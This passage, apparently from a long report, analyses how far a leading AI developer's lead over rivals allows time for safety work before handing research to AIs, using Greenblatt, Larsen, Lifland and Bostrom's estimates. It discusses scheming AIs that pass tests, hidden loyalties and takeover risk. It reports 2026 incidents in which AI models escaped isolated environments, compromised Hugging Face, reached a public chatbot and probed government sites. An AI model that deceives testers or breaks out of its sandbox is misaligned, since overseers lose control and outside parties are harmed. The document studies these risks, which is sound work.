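American policy also determines how many chips Chinese companies can get from abroad. The Institute for Progress says the United States has a 50- to 100-fold advantage over China in producing AI computing power, but only a tenfold advantage in access to it. It attributes the gap to approved sales, smuggling, foreign factories that may be supplying Chinese front companies, and rented data centres outside China. The White House has claimed that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded.

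The lead may already be growing as the United States closes these routes. Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026 that Zhipu had allegedly delayed releases because it could get fewer chips, and that the gap could reach nine months if the crackdown on distillation also worked. The Institute thinks American policy could at best extend the lead to more than two years, but only with tighter control of chips and chipmaking equipment and much less copying. China would have two years to find ways around these restrictions.

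Other supposed Chinese advantages, several of which Qian examines in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, seem less important. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace missing chips. Its companies have plenty of talented researchers, yet of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China's large population doesn't give it much more text to train on, since only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese and much of what people write on Chinese platforms is closed to outside companies.

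### Why catching up gets cheaper

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power. The Institute for Progress says efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year. At tenfold a year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 10,000 a year from now. A rival with a tenth of the leader's chips could train it after a year, and a rival with a sixteenth after about 14 months. This is close to the 13 months the Institute calculated by a different method, though neither number is very certain.

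As training gets cheaper, more companies can afford to reach any fixed level of capability. This doesn't by itself shrink the lead, because the leader can use the same improvements to build something better. But if the danger begins at a certain level, the number of developers who have to hold back grows every year, even if they all stay as far behind the leader as before.

The follower also has to learn the improvements. Epoch AI lists several ways this happens: researchers gossip, change jobs, and reconstruct a rival's methods from its publications. Knowing that an approach has worked for someone else also helps, because a company will then spend more on it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published limited information. After OpenAI released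 o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other companies followed with similar models.

Some of the leader's spending makes training cheaper for its rivals. According to ChinaTalk, top companies pay a premium for new collections of training tasks, which the sellers often offer to others months later for far less. A company that waits can train equally well and spend the savings on something else.

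### What a thief still lacks

Stealing a model can be much faster than imitating it. According to the Institute for Progress, well-resourced state hackers can already steal AI models, and the companies can't currently stop them. The Institute expects foreign adversaries to prioritize stealing a model that can fully automate AI research, since they could use it to build their own models.

Even so, a thief with few chips may not keep up for long. Suppose a state with only a tenth of the leader's computing power steals a model that can do AI research. The state can run only about a tenth as many copies and experiments as the leader, so the leader will probably pull ahead again. In the scenario in AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, China steals American methods and finished models but remains three to six months behind through 2028 because the United States has more computing power.

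This is only limited reassurance, because a stolen model comes without Magma's monitoring. If the model was safe only under that monitoring, the thief can end the time for correction without making any further progress.

### When AI does the research

The leads described so far are based on AI progress continuing at roughly its usual pace. If a leader is six months ahead at that pace and AI then makes research three times as fast, the effect on the lead depends on who gets the faster research.

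If only the leader triples its pace, its lead grows by two months of progress each month. After half a year, a six-month lead becomes 18 months, and the follower, still working at the old pace, would need that long to reach the capability the leader has by then.

If a developer with a six-month lead and its follower both start progressing three times as fast, the gap in capability stays the same, but the follower now needs only two months to reach the leader's current level. The lead in time has therefore shrunk by two-thirds.

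| After six months of faster research | Only the leader is three times as fast | Both are three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in progress at the old pace | 18 months | 6 months |
| Time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level | 18 months | 2 months |
| Time since the leader was at the follower's present level | 6 months | 2 months |

The bottom row shows the lead as Epoch AI measures it. When only the leader speeds up, that measure stays at six months for the whole half-year, because the follower is still passing through levels the leader reached before it accelerated. An official watching this number would think nothing had changed while the real lead tripled. If both sides speed up, the measure temporarily overstates the lead, because the follower's catch-up time falls to two months immediately but the measured gap takes two months to fall that far.

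A more realistic case may lie in between, with the follower speeding up later. Suppose its research speeds up only when its AI is as good as the leader's was when the leader accelerated, which happens in month six. By then the follower is behind by 18 months of progress at the old pace, which it can now cover in six months. The lead is six months again, and a government could truthfully say that China was still half a year behind, but that half-year would now include changes that used to take a year and a half.

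The follower doesn't have to wait that long if it can use the leader's models for its own research. Chinese programmers can work with an American coding model as soon as they get access to it, and distilling it may help them build a similar one. Selling a research-capable model therefore makes it more likely that both sides speed up. If the leader keeps the model in-house, its rivals can't use or distill it unless someone steals it, so the leader is more likely to speed up alone.

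### Who expects the lead to widen

Some people in Washington hope that automated research will widen the American lead. According to Qian, they want to push American AI forward, including by having AI build better AI, so that the country can slow down later. The best argument for this view is about chips, because a country with ten times the computing power can run ten times as many AI researchers and test more of their ideas. The Institute for Progress worries about a similar gap within countries, because a company that automates its research might build internal models far ahead of anything the public can use.

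In the AI Futures Project's scenario, research speeds up sharply in both countries, but the gap stays at three to six months. This is close to the case of the delayed follower. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* also projects that China will match today's most dangerous American models about six months later, but it extrapolates from the present lag and does not forecast the effects of automated research.

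Drafting, in which the leader's progress helps the follower advance, gives some reason to think that both sides would speed up. Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier pulled by a speedboat, who may at times go faster than the boat but never overtakes it, and suggests that if America speeds up, China might too. ChinaTalk observes that China seems closest to the United States in agentic coding, where AI writes and tests software largely by itself. This is another reason to think both would speed up, because most AI research is software work.

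Automation may also do little to speed up progress for anyone. The Institute for Progress notes that shortages of computing power and diminishing returns to research might cancel out the extra work. In August 2026 the evidence conflicted. Anthropic's tests suggested that its Mythos models had started a steeper trend, but Epoch AI's independent scores showed no recent acceleration.

The American advantage in chips makes a steady or growing lead over China more likely than a rapidly shrinking one, as long as the chip restrictions hold and nobody steals the best models. The American companies, however, could easily speed up at almost the same time as one another, because they all have far more computing power than their Chinese competitors, they hire from the same pool of researchers, and several of them are automating their own work. If research at two of these companies ran three times as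 fast, a three-month gap between them would shrink to one month, even if the company behind still had the same amount of research to catch up on.

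## How much safety work a lead buys

A developer can't spend its whole lead on safety. Suppose Magma, the careful developer of the earlier examples, believes that its nearest rival is six months behind. If Magma stops improving its AI for six months, it will have no lead left at the end. If the rival was closer than it looked, Magma will have fallen behind without knowing it. *Slack* is the part of a lead that a developer can spend on safety work before a rival overtakes it:

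slack = lead − error − delay − leakage − reserve

The error is an allowance for misjudging the rival's progress. Test scores are too imprecise to tell a four-month gap from an eight-month one, and companies keep their best models private for months. If Magma estimates its lead at six months, give or take two, it can safely count on only four.

Delay is the time Magma loses in deciding what to do. If it stops training while its managers argue about the next step, each week of argument uses up a week of its lead. Magma can preserve the lead by continuing to train, but its AI may then pass the level at which Magma meant to stop.

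Leakage is whatever the rival learns from Magma during the pause, through departing staff, copied outputs or stolen files. Pausing doesn't prevent this, because the rival can still learn from the model Magma already has. If leaks let the rival do six months of catching up in five, Magma loses a month of its lead. It can lose the entire lead if someone steals the model itself.

The reserve is the part of the lead that must remain after the handoff to AIs, when those AIs still have to deal with competitors. Greenblatt guessed that about a month might be enough.

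These losses don't necessarily shrink when the lead does. A developer that is two months ahead and loses two months in these ways is still in front, but it has no time left for safety work.

### How much time different actors could provide

In October 2025 Greenblatt ranked five plans by the political will they require. The first three, mentioned earlier, allow about ten years under international cooperation (Plan A), one to three years secured by the US government (Plan B), and a leading company's own two to nine months (Plan C). With even less political will, Plans D and E allow almost no extra time, so safety staff have to do what they can while the company continues at close to full speed.

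He estimates that the risk of misaligned AI taking over ranges from 7% under the safest of these plans to 75% under the least safe. He still thinks people should work mainly on improving Plans C and D, where a company's own staff and leaders can make the most difference.

The scenario *AI 2040*, which Greenblatt helped write, has a similar ladder of plans, though its Plan B relies on sabotaging Chinese projects. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports estimates by Eli Lifland, who also helped write the scenario. In these estimates, "takeoff" means the time between AI that can automate coding and AI that could take over.

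| Plan in *AI 2040* | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage of Chinese projects | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation and export controls | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company uses part of its lead | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
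| D: near-maximum-speed race | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise figures, and the last column gives the range of five authors' estimates. The gap between Plans C and D is still notable, because takeoff lasts only about five weeks longer under Plan C but the chance of avoiding a takeover is 15 percentage points higher. Going from C to C+ adds nearly five months but raises that chance by only five points.

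Perhaps the first few weeks of a pause are extremely valuable. It seems more likely that a company willing to pause would also spend more on safety before and after the pause, and would listen more to its safety staff. If so, the length of the pause accounts for only part of the gain in safety.

The two sets of estimates are also far apart. Lifland's figure for the international plan implies a 28% risk of takeover, four times Greenblatt's 7%. The plans differ in detail, but the estimates of two people who worked on the same project would probably be closer if anyone knew how to calculate these risks.

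### What a leading company would do with its lead

Greenblatt and Larsen wrote their alignment roadmap for Plan C and call it a very rough draft. They imagine a responsible leading developer, one to 12 months ahead, that would make large sacrifices to reduce the risk of an AI takeover but would still be inclined to continue development.

In the first stage, the company prepares until AIs either make research labour three times as productive or can do nearly everything a fairly senior research engineer does. In the next stage, the company keeps making its AIs more capable while using them for safety work.

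The pause begins at Min-H, the lowest level of general capability at which a handoff could work. AIs at this level can automate AI research and carry on technical safety work, if people can get them to do it well and honestly. The company stops raising general capability and uses most of its remaining lead to make these AIs trustworthy. It can still improve narrow skills that the handoff requires.

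Nobody knows how advanced Min-H would be. Larsen's 80% confidence range for how much AIs at this level would speed up AI research labour is five to 100 times. If safety research needs a kind of judgement that AIs are unusually bad at, they would have to become very good at everything else before they were ready.

Greenblatt and Larsen choose this stopping point because AIs can do more safety work per week later on, and researchers could then study the systems that will actually take over. They think going further would add danger but not much useful work, because by then the limit would usually be how fast people can understand the results. Their reasoning depends on development up to Min-H being much less dangerous than development beyond it. They expect people to be able to control AIs at that level, but they are not sure.

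#### What has to be ready before the handoff

During the pause, the company has to establish that its AIs aren't scheming, since a schemer could pass every other test. Real schemers would try not to be caught, so Greenblatt and Larsen want researchers to practise on substitutes. They might use an odd training process to produce an AI that schemes, or train one to act as a schemer would. They might also study an AI that only resembles a schemer in some respect. One experiment used a model that wasn't scheming but did change its behaviour according to whom it thought it was talking to, expressing conservative political views only when it was confident that its user was conservative.

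The company also needs tests that resemble the work the AIs will do after the handoff. The hardest part of that work is research whose quality is difficult to judge, such as AI safety research. Testers could ask an AI to rediscover ideas from unpublished papers, because experts know the answers and the AI can't have read them. They could also give it only what people knew in 2005 and check whether its ideas about AI strategy look sensible in hindsight. For alignment, the AIs should follow instructions that come through the proper channel and not try to resist correction.

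Once scheming is no longer a problem and the tests are good, Greenblatt and Larsen think the rest looks like a normal machine learning problem. The company trains its AIs on some of the tests and holds others back to see whether the improvement carries over to tasks the AIs haven't practised.

Outsiders might also have planted a hidden loyalty in the model. Better security could prevent this, and methods for detecting scheming might reveal it. The first option Greenblatt and Larsen list is to do nothing and hope that no adversary is organised enough to try.

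They don't expect companies to follow the roadmap. They guess that a company would raise capability too quickly, then delay the handoff because people wanted to stay involved, until the AIs were moving too fast for anyone to follow. The AIs would then be in charge without anyone having decided to put them there. Such a company might have a six-month lead and never use it.

#### Why some of the lead must remain

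After the handoff, Magma's AIs have to keep their successors trustworthy while staying ahead of competitors, or find a way to stop the competitors. The easiest solution would be to find an alignment method that takes little time and few resources, and share it with everyone. If the method takes a lot of either, rivals in a hurry won't use it, and Magma's AIs would have to stay ahead of those rivals, get governments to restrain them, or sabotage them.

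How long a reserve lasts depends on the safety tax, the extra time and resources needed to build AI safely. Suppose Magma's reserve is a lead that its rival could close in a month if Magma stood still. If safety makes each step take Magma 20% longer than its rival, the rival catches up in six months. If each step takes 50% longer, the rival catches up in three. A one-month lead may therefore be plenty if the AIs quickly find a safety method that slows development only slightly, but far too short if they don't.

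### A budget for a six-month lead

On fairly favourable assumptions, Magma would lose two weeks of its six-month lead to error, a week to delay and a week to leakage, and would keep a month in reserve. That leaves about four months of slack.

AI help lets Magma do more safety work in those four months. Greenblatt estimates that safety research will go about three times as fast, on average, as AIs go from tripling the pace of AI research labour to multiplying it by 15. At that speed, four months of work equals 12 months by the same staff without AI help. If verifying a successor takes that much work, Magma finishes just in time.

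| Change from the first case | Lead | Losses | Slack | Speed of safety work | Ordinary work done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 2 months | 4 months | 3× | 12 months |
| Long lead | 12 months | 2 months | 10 months | 3× | 30 months |
| Short lead | 3 months | 2 months | 1 month | 3× | 3 months |
| Bigger losses | 6 months | 4 months | 2 months | 3× | 6 months |
| Better AI help | 6 months | 2 months | 4 months | 5× | 20 months |
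| Weaker AI help | 6 months | 2 months | 4 months | 2× | 8 months |
| Rival's progress triples too | 2 months | 2 months | None | 3× | None |

Halving the lead from six months to three cuts the safety work by three-quarters, because the losses stay the same. The usual gap between top American companies is closer to three months than six, so the third row may be more realistic than the first.

Magma can reduce these losses, and each week it saves allows the equivalent of three weeks of ordinary work. It could decide in advance what would trigger a pause and who would work on what, which takes little effort and might remove most of the delay. It could also try to lengthen the lead. Greenblatt and Larsen would have AIs work on this, for example by designing technology to verify international agreements or by demonstrating dangers to governments. An extra month of lead allows the equivalent of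 three months of ordinary work, so an effort that gains a month is worthwhile if it takes less work than that.

The speed of safety work is a rough guess. In one of his estimates Greenblatt assumes that

safety speed-up = (AI research speed-up)^0.6

When AIs make AI research three times as fast, safety research goes about 1.9 times as fast. At 15 times, safety research goes about 5.1 times as fast. Larsen's range for Min-H is five to 100 times, which would make safety research 2.6 to 16 times as fast, but Greenblatt expects it to fall somewhat further behind at the upper end. Safety research lags because much of it is confusing and hard to check. AIs also tend to be worse at work whose quality is hard to measure, since developers have less to train them on.

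#### When the rival has the same help

In the most worrying case, shown in the last row of the table, AI triples the rival's rate of progress before Magma pauses. The six-month lead then shrinks to two months, and Magma's losses use up both months. Magma gets its 12 months of ordinary work only if the lead is still six months when it pauses.

We can compare the two effects with Greenblatt's formula, ignoring the losses and assuming that AI speeds up both companies' progress by the same factor. Without AI help on either side, Magma's lead would give it six months of ordinary safety work. If progress is three times as fast, the lead lasts two months and safety work goes 1.9 times as fast, so Magma gets the equivalent of 3.9 months of ordinary work. If progress is 15 times as fast, safety work goes five times as fast, but the lead lasts only 12 days, so Magma gets the equivalent of two months.

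That comparison is probably too pessimistic. The formula starts from research labour, and a company whose researchers work 15 times as fast will progress less than 15 times as fast if its experiments still have to wait for chips. A rival may also get its AI help later than Magma does. But whatever speeds up Magma's safety work may also speed up the competitor behind it, which weakens the usual argument that AI will make short leads sufficient.

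### Work that AI can't hurry

Some tasks may also speed up much less than the threefold average, and the whole job can't end until they are done. In the first section's example, people needed four of the 12 months of verification to understand the results, however fast the AIs worked. If the other eight months of work goes three times as fast, four months of slack is enough for 7.2 months of work at the ordinary pace, instead of 12. To finish all 12, Magma would need about 6.7 months of slack, and so a lead of nearly nine months.

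When humans must do a third of the work, better AI helps less and less. If AIs do the other two-thirds at ten times the speed, four months of slack covers ten months of ordinary work. Even if AIs did their share instantly, it would cover only 12 months, because the human share would take the whole four months.

Greenblatt's estimate covers safety research as a whole, so it may already allow for some of this slow work. In that case the original 12 months is the right total. Even so, Magma can't make up for an unfinished human review by running more experiments.

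Large experiments also have a minimum length. Suppose Magma wants to know whether a new training method prevents scheming. AIs can design the experiment in a day and analyse the results in an hour, but training a model of the relevant size still takes three months. With four months of slack, Magma gets one attempt. It could learn faster by training smaller models, but the results might not hold for the large one.

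Another difficulty is that some changes appear only after long use. Greenblatt and Larsen worry that AIs that keep learning as they work may drift, and could start scheming after passing their tests. Researchers can give AIs a lot of experience in a short time by running them quickly on artificial tasks, but they can't speed up experience that depends on real customers, colleagues or outside events.

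Some projects would take longer than a company's lead lasts. One alternative to a handoff is to copy human brains into computers, so that human minds could run at AI speed and people would have less need to trust AI judgement. In their roadmap, Greenblatt and Larsen suggest with very low confidence that this would take three to five years of enormous effort, even with powerful AIs helping, and they call it almost hopeless for a leading company acting alone.

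Much of the slow work can be done before the pause. Greenblatt and Larsen think that most of the difficulty of using tests could lie in building good ones, and researchers can start building those now. Magma can also train reviewers and rehearse the handoff on weaker AIs. If it does two of the four months of human work beforehand, only two remain for the pause, which helps more than making its AIs several times faster.

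### Pausing early or late

A company that uses its lead to pause today can't use it again next year, so it has to choose when to pause. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues for developing advanced AI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are alive now. For them, waiting has a price, because some will die of illness or old age before a safe superintelligence could have saved them. His simplest model gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, if all goes well. The best delay, in years, is

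t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk that launching today would kill everyone, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ (1/40) and m₁ (1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, it is best to launch at once.

With a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives a best delay of 1.7 years if safety work removes 90% of the remaining risk each year, because most of the risk is soon gone. The best delay is 3.9 years if safety work removes 50% a year, and 9.4 years if it removes 10%. If it removes only 1% a year, the best choice under the formula is to launch immediately, because waiting would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

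This model assumes that safety improves at a constant rate. In a more elaborate version, Bostrom expects a burst of progress once researchers can examine the actual system. Safety improves very quickly for the first weeks or months, quickly for the next year or so, more slowly for several years, and very slowly after that. The best pause in this version often lasts months or a few years.

Suppose the risk is 20% when the system is ready, the first three months of studying it halve the risk, and the next year halves it again. A four-month pause then lowers the risk from 20% to about 9.4%. If safety work done before the system is ready removes only a tenth of the risk per year, four extra months of it lower the risk from 20% to 19.3%. With these numbers, the late pause reduces the risk about 15 times as much as the extra early work.

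A four-month delay does little harm even by Bostrom's accounting. In his simplest model, it is worthwhile if it lowers a 20% risk by about two-thirds of a percentage point. Someone who also cares about future generations would usually accept a longer delay. The rival behind Magma therefore limits its pause far more than the harm from waiting does.

Bostrom is fairly positive about a leader using its own lead for safety work. This kind of delay needs no new regulator, and it can't turn into a permanent ban because it ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that present leads are only a few months.

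#### The case for pausing earlier

Bostrom assumes that safety research will progress in a burst once researchers can study the finished system. This is plausible, since engineers learn more from a real aircraft than from a drawing. But unlike an aircraft, a scheming AI system would try to pass its tests, so researchers may get misleading results and mistake them for rapid progress.

An early pause can also give people more time to think. Before AI speeds up the rival, Magma's six-month lead leaves four months of slack after losses. Once the rival is three times as fast, the same lead may leave none. A late pause is better if Magma mainly needs AI labour and access to the real system and the rival hasn't sped up much, while an early one is better if Magma mainly needs people to understand things and build tests.

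Greenblatt and Larsen prefer a late pause but would stop sooner in three situations. A company with a large lead can pause before Min-H and still have enough time left when it gets there. A company whose control methods won't work at Min-H may have to stop before reaching it, although Greenblatt and Larsen would often accept some of that risk to save time for later. If China advances mainly by using leaked American models and methods, American companies could slow to China's pace and lose very little. This last case would give American companies the most time, but it also requires them to stop racing one another.

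They would go past Min-H before a handoff if their safety methods clearly still worked on more capable AIs and those AIs could get more done. They would also go past it if the company's managers refused to stop, because the safety team could then only wait for better AI help.

The main danger of an early pause is that it could make people less willing to pause again when it would help. Bostrom warns that this may happen if they conclude the first pause was pointless. Better chips and methods may also accumulate during a pause and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. This would be especially bad for Magma, which would have used up its lead before reaching the systems it was worried about.

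### Time to respond to a failed test

The budget so far assumes that verification goes well. In another of Bostrom's models, developers don't know how dangerous their system is when they finish it. They consider seven risk levels equally likely, ranging from 1% to 99% and averaging 50%. They run a test whenever safety work has removed another fifth of the risk. A system with a 30% risk of catastrophe fails that test 30% of the time.

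By the time of the first test, safety work has reduced the average risk to 40%. Under Bostrom's assumptions, a pass lowers the developers' estimate of the risk to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. Under these conditions, the best policy is to launch sooner if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, rather than fix a launch date in advance.

Magma can follow only half of that policy. It can launch sooner after good news, but after bad news it can delay only by whatever slack is left. If a round of testing, retraining and retesting takes six weeks, four months allows two rounds, with a third finishing just too late. If each round has an even chance of producing a successor that passes, Magma has a 75% chance of getting one in time. Otherwise, it must choose between handing off to an AI that has failed its tests and letting the rival overtake it.

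Magma's managers would then be under great pressure to conclude that the test was flawed. Bostrom notes that testing is only useful if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. His model also leaves out the possibility that an AI knows it is being tested. A scheming AI might pass every round of testing, lowering the developers' estimate of the risk each time without changing the real risk.

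### Whether a few months could be enough

Kokotajlo doesn't think anyone could solve alignment in three months, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of his 80,000 Hours interview. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project recommend a ten-year delay, which suggests roughly how much time they think should be spent on alignment.

They have also written a story about how a company's pause might go. They call the plan it describes "better than Plan D, but still a bad plan", and doubt that a few months of safety work would be enough, since they expect the safety teams to be understaffed, hurried and overconfident. In Hamamoto's retelling, the leading American company reluctantly stops just before AI research becomes fully automatic. Its competitors catch up and China closes in. The companies then tell the president that they can spend 20% of their computing power on safety and still move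 comfortably faster than China, and development resumes.

The opposing view is that verification could go quickly once powerful AIs are available. Greenblatt thinks researchers could probably make progress by building a test, seeing what fails, fixing it and trying again, as engineers do in other fields. A thousand AI researchers could try many fixes at once. The AIs that take over the work would only have to do the next step better than people could, even if they were imperfect and didn't know how to align a superintelligence. If Bostrom is right about a burst of early progress, even a short pause would be long enough for most of it.

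The two sides disagree mostly about scheming. If Magma's AIs are honestly trying to help, the remaining work is large but fairly ordinary, and several months of fast AI labour might well be enough. If some of them may be scheming, Magma can't fully trust the labour that was supposed to save it time, and people would have to check the most important work at human speed. Some critics go further and expect any AI that can do the hardest safety research to be too dangerous to use for it. In that case, a longer lead would help only if people used the extra time to do that research themselves.

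Neither side can cite a case of anyone verifying a successor of this kind, so there is no record of how long it takes. The optimistic account needs more things to go right. The lead has to last even as the rival speeds up, the tests have to work on AIs that might want to deceive the testers, and the first or second attempt has to succeed. Greenblatt and Larsen accept that their methods could fail without anyone noticing, or because researchers can't repeat the cycle of testing and fixing fast enough.

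Greenblatt and Larsen write that the most likely outcome of their plan is arguably a takeover by misaligned AI. Lifland's estimates are consistent with this. He gives a company that uses part of its lead a 40% chance of avoiding a takeover, compared with 25% in a race. Greenblatt and Larsen also expect companies to act much less reasonably than their roadmap proposes.

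## What happens when one company or country slows down alone

The leading AI companies have published rules for when they would slow down, and some of those rules depend on what competitors do. If a rival has caught up, a company can follow such a rule and still continue without having shown that its AI is safe.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its pledge to halt risky development with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which limits how long it has to wait. An appendix, quoted in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, requires Anthropic to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it either has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe or no longer has a lead over its competitors.

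If Magma followed this policy with a two-month lead, it would wait two months at most, even if verifying its successor took 12 months. A company with no lead wouldn't have to wait at all. If three companies had the same policy and were tied, none of them would have to wait, even if all three thought a delay was necessary.

The post also describes a hypothetical case of the policy in use. Anthropic, two months ahead, finds that it can no longer show that its AI is well behaved or that its controls work. Its safety researchers have enough influence to enforce a delay, but the company is losing perhaps $2 billion in market value a day. The author expects the company to try the cheapest fixes before stopping any training.

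In 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Rodriguez (2026) paraphrases this as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well." The framework is stricter than this paraphrase, because OpenAI would have to confirm what the rival had done, announce the change to its requirements, judge that the change didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

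The clause makes some sense for misuse. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from one company's AI, another company prevents less harm by refusing them. It makes much less sense for loss of control, because a second AI that nobody can correct adds to the danger from the first. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

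Google DeepMind took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The company described its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers did the same.

Executives have also made promises that don't mention rivals, or that reject competition as an excuse. Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026) reported that Altman wrote in September that no competitive pressure among American companies should justify recklessness. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. Zvi replies that Amodei hasn't explained why the company would notice if that were true. Neither executive named a test outsiders could use to check whether he had kept his word.

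### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped parts of its work several times during the year. The first stoppage, a small one, came during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, when staff saw kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access to the model and used the failures to write new tests (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026).

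A larger pause followed in August, for two reasons. In July, OpenAI models had escaped from an isolated test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a different, unreleased model, might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, but continued smaller ones.

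OpenAI used the pause to isolate its research systems better and monitor more of them. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that staff must now pause a training run or test if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. With a fixed supply of chips, a company that monitored all its work this way would lose about as much work each year as in a pause of nearly nine weeks. A permanent safeguard can therefore reduce a company's lead more than a short pause does.

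Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, did not join the August pause. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, it had said that the safeguards in its 186-page report made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. But Anthropic did slow some of its work that summer. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability, froze some of its reinforcement learning environments and paused non-essential training. It was responding to incidents in which its models had reached outside systems during tests, so the slowdown doesn't show that Anthropic was reciprocating OpenAI's restraint.

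The September pause covered more work but was probably shorter. On September 20, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be searching an offline copy of the web found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes. OpenAI abandoned that training run for good, then paused all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models until it confirmed the repair and did further testing, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services kept running.

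OpenAI announced this pause on September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. It expected to have to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Training resumed six days later, on October 1 (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*). Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. Later in October, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had repaired those affecting its safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't checked the repairs.

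OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. Cancelling a release doesn't stop a company from using what it has learned to train the next model. Even so, this may be the most informative case for the bridging strategy, because the problem was in the model itself and better network filters wouldn't have fixed it.

Anthropic's delay is the longest of these interruptions to training and the only one that didn't follow an incident. The company postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue. Anthropic has reassigned dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, is reassigning more than 100 others, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied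 in January.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research that would make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the wait is meant as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

The wait sets Anthropic back by less than two weeks, because staff can keep using the previous model. Anthropic loses a little over two days each time if the new model would make research 20% faster, and a week if it would double the speed. As AI gets better at research, the wait will set the company back further, and the temptation to classify capability work as safety work will grow.

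Competitors kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker lists four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and November 18. Google says the last of these ranks first on an index of coding agents. Anthropic itself released two new models on November 9.

### How long the pauses were compared with leads

In October Amodei described an earlier delay that may have been a bigger setback. Tech Trenches quotes him as saying that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. The table compares the delays with a three-month lead, typical of the top American companies, and with the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed American ones on average.

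| Delay | Length | Share of a three-month lead | Share of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, reinforcement learning, August | 2 weeks | 15% | 7% |
| OpenAI, most capable models, September | 6 days from the announcement | 7% | 3% |
| Anthropic, first stage of training, from November | At least 6 weeks | 46% | 20% |
| Anthropic, release of Mythos, February to June | About 4 months | 133% | 57% |

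Neither of OpenAI's pauses was long enough to lose a typical lead. Anthropic's six-week pause could be, since one recent lead between top American companies lasted only four weeks. METR estimates, according to WPXI, that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. On that measure, a six-week pause now loses about as much progress as a 12-week pause would have then.

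All of this is far short of what Magma needs. Verifying a successor would take 12 months, and six weeks is less than an eighth of that. The companies also spent much of their time on network security and protection against theft.

Rivals had little chance to follow when one company slowed down, so these cases don't show that they never would. OpenAI announced its two-week pause after it was over, and its September pause ended within a week of the announcement. Anthropic mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its stock market documents in October but explained it fully only on November 30. To find out whether rivals would reciprocate, a company would have to announce a pause in advance, say under what conditions it would extend the pause, and keep it going long enough for others to respond.

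The cases also can't show how much a pause harms the company that makes it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the company paused in September "at a real competitive cost" but gives no figure. OpenAI also complains that it has to make such decisions without knowing what standards other companies follow. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it published its reasons for the delay, but Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors judged the decision.

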